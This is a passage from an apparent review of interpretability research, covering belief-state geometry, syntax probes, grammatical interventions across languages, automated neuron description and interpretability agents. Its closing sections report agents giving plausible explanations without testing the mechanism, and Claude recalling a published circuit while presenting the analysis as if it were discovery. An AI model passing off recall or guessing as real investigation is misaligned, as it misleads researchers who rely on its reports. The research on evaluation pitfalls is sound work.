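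A match between states does not show how the network moves from one to the next, a limitation listed in the blog version of *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) explained much of this process for Mess3. The formula above updates the belief one symbol at a time, but attention handles all the positions at once. They worked out the best approximation attention can make, in which each earlier symbol separately shifts the belief by an amount that shrinks with distance. For one of their settings, they predicted that a symbol's weight would be multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, and the attention in the trained network closely followed this curve. Adding the shifts together produces the wrong fractal, which the feed-forward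 block then turns into the correct one.

This comes closer to full recovery than the work on phrase structure, because the theory predicts what the parts do as well as what they represent. But the languages are much simpler, with only three hidden states and three symbols, and nobody knows the hidden states for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for similar shapes in models trained on natural text, but says that confirming what they mean would require tests that don't yet exist. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) proposes a compromise in which researchers generate realistic text influenced by a hidden variable they choose. They then know what probabilities a model that tracks the variable should assign to its possible values at each point.

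### Many partial grammars

These experiments compare a network with a single grammar or machine. In the series of posts *My January alignment theory Nanowrimo*, Vaintrob (2025) suggests that a network may instead learn many overlapping partial grammars.

Some partial grammars are sets of rules, such as "q is followed by u" and "i comes before e except after c", and a string must obey all of them to belong to the language. Each rule alone accepts far too many strings. A transformer can combine such rules easily, because each one adds to or subtracts from the score of a possible next token. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding them multiplies the probabilities, and a token that badly violates one rule becomes very unlikely whatever the other rules contribute.

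Other partial grammars are alternatives, such as English and Russian, and adding their scores can sometimes work too. Suppose an English grammar subtracts 46 from the score of every Cyrillic letter and a Russian grammar subtracts 46 from every Latin one. At the start of a text, every letter loses 46 from one of the grammars. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Text that mixes the alphabets is penalised twice. Vaintrob expects large models to switch between languages in a more complicated way, partly so that both languages can share knowledge such as mathematics.

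Partial grammars can also be unreliable. In the version of modular addition that averages positions on a circle, each circle alone gives the wrong answer for about a third of inputs. The errors look random, so different circles seldom give the same wrong answer, and adding their scores together gives the right one.

If language models work like this, extracting a grammar from them is harder. The generating grammar might not be represented anywhere in the network, even if the network's behaviour matches it perfectly. A researcher who isolated one circle would find a rule that fails a third of the time, and might reasonably dismiss it. A faithful description would have to list the partial grammars, explain how they combine, and distinguish general rules from memorised strings, since a memorised string also counts as a partial grammar, one that accepts only that string. Apart from modular addition,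 this is mostly a way of thinking about networks, and Vaintrob doesn't show that a transformer trained on a context-free grammar works this way.

Some evidence suggests that networks at least divide a language into parts when they can. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five small random processes, so nothing in the data marked the parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. The transformers ended up using about 10, although they had room for more. When the processes depended on one another, the transformers still began by separating them, which made their predictions less accurate, and only gradually used more dimensions. This is encouraging for extraction, because five small descriptions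 are much easier to find and read than one huge one.

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) studied a stricter kind of part, the rules needed to expand a particular nonterminal, such as the rules for arithmetic expressions in a programming language. They proved that a model's excess loss on a grammar is the sum of its excess losses on such parts, so researchers can work out which part a model has learned badly. The small transformers they trained improved on all the parts at once, whereas children master simple structures first. Researchers therefore can't count on finding a stage of training at which a network has learned one part and nothing else.

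### Good predictions from the wrong rules

A network can score perfectly on its training and test examples without having learned the language. Weiss and colleagues found such cases "annoyingly frequent". They trained one network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Using their extraction method, they found within seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The best automaton they could extract had 134 states and did barely better than chance on the training examples, so the network had apparently learned something much more complicated than the short rule behind the data.

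*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* reports that a transformer can score perfectly on a common measure of accuracy despite having learned the wrong language. A transformer trained only on legal strings never learns to recognise when a string has already broken the rules. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had a similar problem. Those trained only on correct strings completed such strings well, but they completed only about 30% of strings correctly when random symbols replaced 15% of the opening. Including errors in the training data raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error.

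Rare strings cause the same problem even when a model predicts probabilities very accurately. If each bracket has a 30% chance of containing another, only about six strings in a million will be nested more than ten deep, and a model can fail on all of them with almost no effect on its average loss. Schulz and colleagues demonstrated this by giving a small transformer longer and longer bracket strings for which the correct prediction was always the same. The error stayed low when the extra length came from more brackets at the same depth, but grew when it came from deeper nesting.

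GPT-5.1 Instant was also tested on ten long arithmetic expressions. It solved all five shallow ones but only two of the five nested seven levels deep. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, solved all ten. This sample is too small to establish much about large models.

A network that fails on deeply nested input may still have learned the recursive rule. Schulz and colleagues suspect that their small transformer could handle very deep nesting with the right weights, but that training doesn't find them. A person who understands brackets can also lose count twenty levels down. To tell a wrong rule from a limited memory, researchers would have to find out what the network is tracking when it starts to make mistakes.

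## Recovering the grammar of English and other natural languages

Nobody has a complete set of rules for English to check a model against, but researchers have partial descriptions. Linguists have marked up the structure of thousands of real sentences by hand, and they have theories about which constructions work the same way. Most research on grammar in language models takes one of these descriptions and looks for it inside a model.

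### A sentence's tree as a set of distances

Dependency grammar links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The cat chases the mouse", both nouns depend on "chases" and each "the" depends on its noun. The links form a tree, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Cat" is one link from "chases" and two from "mouse".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the same distances among a model's activations. Their structural probe is a matrix $B$, trained so that

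$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d(i, j)$$

where $h_i$ is the activation at word $i$ and $d(i,j)$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$. A small example shows how points in space can represent a tree. Put "chases" at the origin and make each link a step of length 1 in a new perpendicular direction:

$$\text{chases} = (0,0,0,0), \quad \text{cat} = (1,0,0,0), \quad \text{mouse} = (0,1,0,0)$$

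$$\text{the}_1 = (1,0,1,0), \quad \text{the}_2 = (0,1,0,1)$$

The squared distance between "cat" and "mouse" is 1 + 1 = 2, and between the two occurrences of "the" it is 4. Both match the distances in the tree. Without squaring, they would be about 1.4 and 2, which don't match. To draw the tree for a new sentence, a researcher calculates the distance between every pair of words and joins all the words using links whose total length is as short as possible.

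Hewitt and Manning found matrices that did this for BERT and for ELMo, an older recurrent model, but not for their baselines. They concluded that whole syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of these models' activations.

### How much of the work the probe does

A probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as on their materials. To measure the skill, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. "Walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can score well only by memorising words. They then calculate

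$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scored 97% on real parts of speech and 90% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 7 points, so most of its success could come from memorising which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

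*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe memorises each word's label. This is a fair criticism of selectivity as an exact measure, but a low score is still a useful warning that the probe may be mostly learning the task itself rather than reading grammar from the model's representations.

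### Adding direction to distance

The structural probe can't show who is chasing whom, because the distances between words are the same in "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat". In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) added this information with a polar probe. They trained a matrix so that the step from a verb to its subject points the same way in every sentence, and the step from a verb to its object points in a perpendicular direction.

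They tested whether links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than links of different types, where guessing scores 50%. The polar probe scored 95% and the structural probe 74%. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 50%, so the probe could not have learned this from the labels alone.

A stricter test counts a link as correct only if its label and direction are also right. On this test, the polar probe got 70% of links right in BERT-large, 63% in Llama 2 7B and 61% in Mistral 7B. Diego-Simón and colleagues write that these coordinates "fully" represent syntactic trees, which seems too strong given that the probe gets at least three links in ten wrong.

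The two goals of the probe also conflict slightly. In the example, the links from "the" to "cat" and from "the" to "mouse" are of the same type, so they should point in the same direction. But then the squared distance between the two occurrences of "the" falls from 4 to 2. The recovered tree is still correct, because linked words remain closer together than unlinked ones. A probe can therefore recover a correct tree even if many of the longer distances are wrong.

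### Where the probes fail

Most links in ordinary text are short, so an average over such text hides how probes do on harder sentences. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, therefore generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary one property at a time. When they put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words cut accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. Depth in the tree also mattered, and for links ten levels down in real sentences, the probes did only about as well as the raw activations with no probe.

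Even in sentences with only one prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. It did worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, presumably because the verb form then didn't help to tell them apart.

But the predictability of the words made little difference to the probes' results, which suggests that the probes find something closer to structure than to a list of words that often occur together. Linguists have long used Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to show that people can recognise a sentence's structure even when its words make no sense together.

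The errors could come from the probe or from the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that their training sentences mostly contain links between neighbouring words, and that a model might store trees in a curved form that no linear probe can read accurately. Evidence from a later model suggests that the probe causes at least some of the errors. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B almost always chose the right verb in sentences like "The parents near the cars were". If similar models can find the subject where a probe can't, the probes' trees don't reliably show how the models analyse sentences.

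### An English direction that changes Spanish verbs

Interventions are a stronger test. Those by Lasri and colleagues and by Schiffman showed that models use directions for grammatical number when choosing a verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) asked in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* whether a model uses the same direction for two languages.

Researchers studied Gemma 2B, a Google model, on sentences such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager has". They ran the model on the plural version of the sentence and copied in activations from the singular version, one component at a time, to see which made "has" more likely. One attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect. At the position before the verb, its output varied mainly along one direction, which separated singular subjects from plural ones.

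A single neuron in the same layer reads much of this signal. Positive activation promotes "are" and "were", and negative activation promotes "is" and "has". Negative activation also promotes a few other words, including the plural Spanish verb "continúan", so the neuron does not perfectly separate singular from plural verbs.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà calculated the direction from 50 English examples and then changed the head's output on Spanish sentences:

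$$a' = a \pm \alpha v$$

Here $a$ is the head's output, $v$ is the English direction and $\alpha$ scales $v$ to the same length as $a$. After "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer"), the model should continue with a singular verb such as "era" ("was"). Adding the direction made the plural form more likely than the singular, and subtracting it for sentences with plural subjects did the reverse. The other likely next words mostly stayed the same, so the change did not simply disrupt the model.

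This is much stronger evidence of a general category than a probe that worked on both languages would be. But English and Spanish are related and both mark number on verbs, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested only one model. The Spanish circuit also depended more on a later layer, where some neurons were not specific to English.

### "What did she buy?"

Filler-gap dependencies, in which a word is missing from its usual place, are a harder test than agreement, which concerns a few word endings. In "What did she buy?", "what" is the object of "buy", although objects normally follow the verb in English. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap. Relative clauses ("the lamp that she bought") and clefts ("It was the lamp that she bought") also have gaps. Many theories treat all of these as one phenomenon, so a model that had learned the general rule should handle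 them with the same mechanism.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested seven such constructions in three Pythia models with between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used pairs like "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". A full stop can follow the first, but the second needs an object such as "him". They trained a direction $a$, of length 1, so that the following swap would make the model treat the second sentence like the first:

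$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

Here $s$ is the activation in the sentence with a gap and $b$ is the activation in the one without. For instance, if $a$ is (1, 0), $s$ is (5, 2) and $b$ is (1, 7), the result is (5, 7). The intervention copies one coordinate from $s$ into $b$ and leaves the rest of $b$ unchanged. This method is called distributed alignment search.

To test for a shared mechanism, Boguraev and colleagues trained the direction on some constructions and used it on another. For example, a direction learned from questions might make the model expect a full stop after "It was clear that the man liked", as if the sentence were a cleft. Directions transferred significantly better between filler-gap constructions than to two control tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. Directions learned from common constructions tended to transfer to rarer ones. The researchers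 suggest that rare constructions don't occur often enough for a model to develop a separate mechanism for each.

Two of their results don't fit a simple rule. Transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person ("who") and the other about a thing ("what"), although that shouldn't affect the structure. Directions from one-clause sentences also worked poorly in the middle of two-clause sentences, such as "Who did the man say that the woman liked?", whereas a fully general rule would apply across any number of clauses. Their effect was strong at the start, where the number of clauses isn't yet clear, dropped at the first verb, and recovered by the last one.

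### A check with a method that needs no training

Distributed alignment search learns its direction from examples, so it could pick up features specific to those examples instead of the grammar. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested the learned directions on sentences with entirely new vocabulary and found that they generalised poorly. Copying whole activations from one sentence to another, which requires no training, gave consistent results with both the original and the new vocabulary.

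With this simpler method, Kumon and Yanaka still found a shared mechanism. In Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads, two in one layer and one two layers later, carried information about the filler to the verb in all the filler-gap constructions they studied. The pattern was similar in larger Pythia models and in two Gemma 3 models, the larger of which has 12 billion parameters. So the main conclusion of Boguraev and colleagues holds up, but the exact directions they found may be less general than they appear.

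Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the outputs of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested Pythia 1B on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model's judgments of filler-gap sentences mostly improved where there was room for improvement. It also got better at other things, including subject-verb agreement when another noun comes between the subject and verb. The heads therefore seem to do something more general than handle filler-gap sentences, perhaps tracking which words belong together across a distance.

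Not every topic in a grammar textbook corresponds to one mechanism. The words "any" and "ever" are acceptable only in some contexts. "No student has liked any" sounds fine, but "The student has liked any" sounds wrong. According to one classic theory, these words need a context in which a claim about a group also holds for any part of it. For example, if no student ran, then no tall student ran. Kumon and Yanaka studied eight contexts that allow these words and found that the important components varied from one to another. The model may have learned several narrower rules instead of the theory's single rule. Or different heads may write the same information to the residual stream, in which case the contexts would share a rule despite using different components.

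How general a mechanism looks also depends on the stage of training. Questions inside a sentence ("I know who the man liked") are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was …"). In Pythia 1B, the effect for the common construction had nearly reached its final strength by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the effect for the rare one was still weaker at step 10,000. The model eventually used the same attention heads for both constructions.

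### From 12 heads to 125

A circuit for one kind of sentence can look small because the test is easy. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to choose between forms such as "walks" and "walk". Africa ranked the model's 144 heads by their effect on the choice, then added them one at a time while replacing the outputs of the heads not yet added with values from random prompts.

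| Type of sentence | Heads in circuit | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular name ("Alice") | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Plural ("Alice and Bob") | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Negation ("Alice does not") | 29 | 53% | 91% |
| Irregular verbs | 97 | 82% | 93% |
| All conditions combined | 125 | 80% | 100% |

Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so the circuits for plurals and negation hardly work. The 12-head circuit could pass its test by favouring "-s" without checking the subject, because the right answer for a singular name in the present tense always has that ending. A circuit with 125 of the 144 heads is nearly the whole model.

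Africa warns against drawing strong conclusions from the failures, because adding heads one at a time can miss groups that work only together. The search also considered only attention heads, but most parts of the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia 1B are neurons. That circuit is a much better explanation, but it covers a narrow set of sentences. Nobody has shown how much larger it would have to be to handle negation, irregular verbs and subjects joined by "and".

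Whole heads are also coarse units. Samuel Marks and others introduced sparse feature circuits, which use the entries of sparse autoencoders as the parts. There are too many entries to test one by one, so the method estimates all their effects together:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\,(f' - f)$$

Here $m$ could be the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is", $f$ is an entry's activation for "The keys to the cabinet", and $f'$ is its activation for "The key to the cabinet". Multiplying the derivative by the change in activation estimates how much that entry affects $m$. The estimate can be poor when the effect isn't linear, so researchers often use a slower, more accurate version. The result is a shortlist of parts whose functions people may be able to name.

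### Grammatical features in many languages

Brinkmann and colleagues applied this method to 23 languages. They used Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed to be multilingual. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as gender, number or tense, they trained a probe on a middle layer and found the 32 autoencoder entries that most influenced the probe.

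Pairs of languages shared up to half of these entries. One entry was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every entry that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the probes for Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those entries lowered accuracy to 64%. The probes therefore get most of their information from a small set of shared entries.

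The overlap was similar in both models, which is surprising if shared categories require balanced training in many languages. It suggests that Llama 3 may reuse categories it learned mainly from English, and these could be biased towards English. Languages divide up grammar differently, and nouns with the same meaning often have different genders even in related languages.

The experiment is also limited because Brinkmann and colleagues added up the activations for all the words in a sentence before giving them to the probe. An entry could therefore indicate that a sentence contains a plural without showing which word is plural. This matters for grammar because a model has to identify the subject to choose the right verb form.

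They then tested whether the entries affect what a model writes by setting a single entry to an unusually high or low value while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, tense or gender in the translation and rarely changed the other two, so the shared entries seem to be part of how the model handles grammar. But for some concepts, changing one entry was not enough. Extreme values sometimes produced nonsense, and some entries that strongly affected a probe had less effect on the model's writing.

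### What an extracted grammar would have to do

All these findings together would still not make a grammar. In "Which keys did she say were missing?", the verb "were" has to agree with "keys", which is at the front of the sentence, leaving the place just before the verb empty. A model needs both agreement and a filler-gap dependency to get this right, and separate accounts of the two don't explain how the model combines them. A grammar uses a limited number of rules to cover an unlimited number of sentences, so it mostly has to describe how the rules combine.

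Someone should also be able to generate sentences from an extracted grammar without running the model, then check that the model treats them as acceptable English. Probes and lists of attention heads can't be used to generate sentences this way, because they only describe what happens while the model is running.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) may have come closest to writing down rules, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They extracted rules for the autoencoder entries of GPT-2 Small's attention layers. Under a typical rule, "English" becomes more likely when a certain word earlier in the text is followed by another such as "speaks". Other rules cancel the effect when a particular word, perhaps "Montreal", is present. About 100 rules of the simple kind described most entries well, but even in the first layer, over a quarter of the entries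 also had cancelling rules. A person can read these rules and a computer can run them, but they concern particular words, not categories such as "subject", and they cover one type of component.

A grammar also has to reject ungrammatical sentences. This is difficult to test in a language model, which gives every sentence some probability, and even a grammatical sentence can be very unlikely, as Chomsky's example shows. Researchers usually compare a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one instead. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that 25 models, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, all preferred the grammatical sentences in BLiMP more often than chance. But *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German articles, points out that such scores don't show whether a model uses abstract rules or memorised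 patterns.

A gap normally can't be inside a relative clause, so English speakers reject "What did she meet the man who bought?" Linguists call such clauses islands. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) explains that the restriction applies to all filler-gap constructions, however different they look. Sentences that violate it would be especially informative, because if researchers had extracted the model's rule for gaps, the rule should predict which clauses the model treats as islands. The experiments on shared directions didn't test this.

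The rules should also correctly predict how the model handles constructions and words that played no part in finding them. Boguraev and colleagues took a step toward this by leaving out one construction at a time, and Kumon and Yanaka did so by using new vocabulary. The rules should predict the model's mistakes too, because the aim is to recover the model's grammar rather than a textbook's. For example, if a model chooses the wrong verb after three nested clauses, the rules should predict that error.

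Finally, the rules have to correspond to something inside the model, since a linguist could write a grammar that matched a model's behaviour without looking at its weights. If a rule uses grammatical number, changing the model's representation of number should change every sentence that depends on the rule and no others. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's experiment comes closest to this, but only for one grammatical category in one type of sentence.

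No work published by December 2026 appears to meet all of these requirements for English or any other natural language. The studies also use models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading ones, so their results can't show whether larger models have cleaner grammatical categories or more ways of doing the same thing.

### Whether linguists would call it grammar

Linguists disagree about what even a successful extraction would show. Boguraev and colleagues think studying the inner workings of language models can improve theories of syntax. For example, they found that it matters whether a filler is a person or a thing, which the usual accounts of these constructions leave out. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how consistent behaviour must be to count as following a rule. The uneven transfer they found could mean that models have learned a noisy version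 of the human rule, or that the rule is fuzzy in people, who make mistakes and whose languages are full of exceptions.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, draw a different lesson from a similar experiment. They studied a small model trained on 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. On a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect and anything above 8 is strong, directions learned from questions scored 10.6 on new questions but only 6.2 on sentences like "The author, the teacher liked". After 10 million words, equivalent to ages two to five, the effects were weak, around 3, yet children show some sensitivity to these dependencies by 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that people must start with language-specific biases that the model lacks.

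Steven Piantadosi and others have argued the opposite, that the success of language models undermines the case for such inborn knowledge. Both arguments are about how children learn. A model could need far more text than a child and still learn a grammar, so Desai and Nair's comparison is better evidence against treating models as children than against being able to extract rules from them. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) avoids this dispute by treating language models as models of linguistic theories and making no claims about how people acquire language.

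Researchers also have to choose which theory of grammar to compare a model with. Dependency grammar links words directly, while other theories group them into phrases, and a probe trained on either kind of tree will tend to find that kind. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest training probes on several kinds and seeing which fits best. This would be informative if the probes were equally powerful, but it could only rank theories linguists have already proposed, and a model's own way of organising sentences might not match any of them.

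## Whether AI systems can do the reverse-engineering

The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues traced covers one kind of sentence in a small model. A complete account of a large model would need similar work on everything it can do, which is more labour than people can supply. In one project, an expert took about 3.6 minutes to describe a neuron. At that rate, describing all of GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons would take about 140 years of full-time work, and the descriptions would only be a start. Optimists therefore expect AI systems to do most of the work, and many forecasts of progress depend on whether they can.

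### Scoring a description

The usual method for describing a neuron uses two language models. The explainer reads passages that make the neuron fire strongly and writes a short description, such as "plural nouns". The simulator reads this description and some new passages, and guesses how strongly the neuron fires on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations:

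$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the simulator's guess, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the guesses are no help. Suppose the explainer has proposed two descriptions of a neuron, and the test has only four tokens:

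| Token | Real activation | Guess from "plural nouns" | Guess from "household objects" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| lamps | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| cabinet | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.94 | 0.54 |

For "plural nouns", the numerator is 80 and the denominator is √(72 × 100), or about 85, so the score is 0.94. The word "cabinet" lowers the score for "household objects". Halving every guess would leave both scores unchanged, so a description can score well even if it leads the simulator to guess the wrong strengths.

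### From GPT-2 to Llama

In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, GPT-4 did worse than people, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

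A year later, Transluce applied an improved version to Llama 3.1 8B (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). The researchers had the explainer write many candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the highest-scoring one. For example, one neuron fires on the letters "ab" in words such as "stab" and "LAB". A candidate that listed such fragments scored 0.86, while one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The researchers also trained small models to do the explaining and simulating cheaply. Describing all 458,752 neurons cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each.

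On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, although the expert could see the scores and revise. This comparison may favour the automatic descriptions, because Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on descriptions from a similar explainer. With a simulator that had no such training, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so they depend heavily on the simulator.

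OpenAI's average in 2023 was 0.151, but Choi and colleagues used a different model, text and simulator, so the increase doesn't measure progress in explanation alone. Even guesses with a correlation of 0.61 account for only about 37% of the variance in a neuron's activations.

### What a good score can miss

Choi and colleagues tested each description mainly on the passages that made the neuron fire most strongly, plus a few random ones. If the neuron in the table also fired weakly on closing brackets, the description "plural nouns" could still score highly, because few test passages would include those weak activations. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, and they found "bible" neurons that were active on unrelated text. The problem may be smaller in some models, since Tigges and colleagues found that extreme activations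 account for most of a neuron's influence in the Qwen model they studied.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposed two stricter tests and applied them to OpenAI's descriptions of neurons. The first checks whether a neuron fires on all text containing the concept in its description, such as plural nouns, and on no other text. The second changes the neuron's activation to see whether this affects how the model uses the concept. Choi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that automatic descriptions are often imprecise.

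Knowing when a neuron fires doesn't reveal what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it could count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get the same score in both cases. Choi and colleagues likewise say that their descriptions cover what a model represents, but not how it computes.

### Grouping neurons into an explanation

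Transluce next looked for the neurons that produce a particular behaviour. To study subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues compared phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent" and kept the neurons with the largest estimated effects on the verb form. Estimating these effects takes only one backward pass through the model, the same kind of calculation that training uses.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to keep the model's preference for the correct verb almost as strong as before when all the others were held at their average activations. Averaging the 200 instead removed nearly all of the preference. The count includes a neuron once for each position where it is used, and the attention heads operated normally throughout. Identifying these neurons still leaves the task of working out what they do together.

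*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated that step too. It records which earlier tokens make a neuron fire and which possible next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. It then groups neurons with similar records, and language models write and score a description of each group.

These records are more useful than the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. After the first three layers, the preceding eight tokens are often not enough to explain why a neuron fires. Neurons that respond to the same text can also have opposite effects on the output. Standard clustering methods often group such neurons together, and 10% to 23% of the pairs within a group have directly opposed effects. The method Arora and colleagues chose reduced that share to 0.1% or less.

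Arora and colleagues tested the system on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they switched off the group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off a group labelled as producing the first token of a capital city made the model answer "Texas". The labels therefore described something the model uses. But researchers already knew that models answer this question by first finding the state and then its capital, and Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand.

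A simpler method also works on these questions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give descriptions of the features in an attribution graph to GPT-5 mini and ask it to group them. Labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours, while this method costs 3 to 61 cents. It found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions.

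On arithmetic, however, its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers had already found. GPT-5 mini receives only the descriptions, the prompt and the model's likely next tokens. It gets no information about which layer a feature is in or how features affect one another, which an explanation of a calculation needs.

Group labels can also go untested. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses an earlier Transluce tool that scores its descriptions of single neurons, then summarises groups of these descriptions in titles. The tool never tests the titles against activations, so a title may be inaccurate even if every description in its group is accurate.

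### Agents that choose their own experiments

An agent can go further by proposing an explanation, designing, coding and running an experiment to test it, and revising the explanation. To measure how well agents do this, researchers need circuits whose workings they already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from known programs and then retrained so that their weights looked more natural.

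One of these transformers outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c, x, a", it should return 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A feed-forward layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results. The agent receives a list of the important components and some examples of inputs and outputs, and has to work out what each component does. A good test is to swap the feed-forward layer's activations between an "x" and another token, and see whether the model then counts the other token instead of the "x".

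The best agent correctly identified the overall task in 83% of cases, but its descriptions of the components earned only 59% of the available marks. The agents' first ideas usually fitted their observations, and most failures came when they tried to test those ideas. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tests were weaker. In one case, an agent proposed that a component gathered information from earlier tokens to detect spam, then planned an experiment that didn't check whether the component gathered any information.

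Khan and colleagues' system requires the agent to attempt a test. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without this requirement. Claude Code intervened on the model in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and guessed the task from the examples without loading the model in the other four. Yet it identified the overall task exactly as often as Khan and colleagues' system did when both used Sonnet 4.6. An agent can therefore identify the task correctly by giving a plausible explanation, without any evidence about the mechanism.

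The 84 circuits have only about two components on average, so Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit with ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Sonnet 4.6's ten descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a component containing information about the answer as one that must help produce it. Researchers can make the same mistake when a probe succeeds. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but the results show that an agent's success can depend heavily on the model it runs on.

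### When the agent already knows the answer

Published circuits are less artificial, but a model may have read about them during training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuit analyses from earlier papers. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, and its explanations were often close to the human ones. A simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an immediate answer did about as well.

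One of the circuits was the one Wang and colleagues found for completing sentences like "John gave a drink to". Without running any experiments, Claude could list many of the circuit's attention heads by number and say what they did. It had given no sign of recognising the task during the analysis and had mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader could easily have mistaken recall for discovery.

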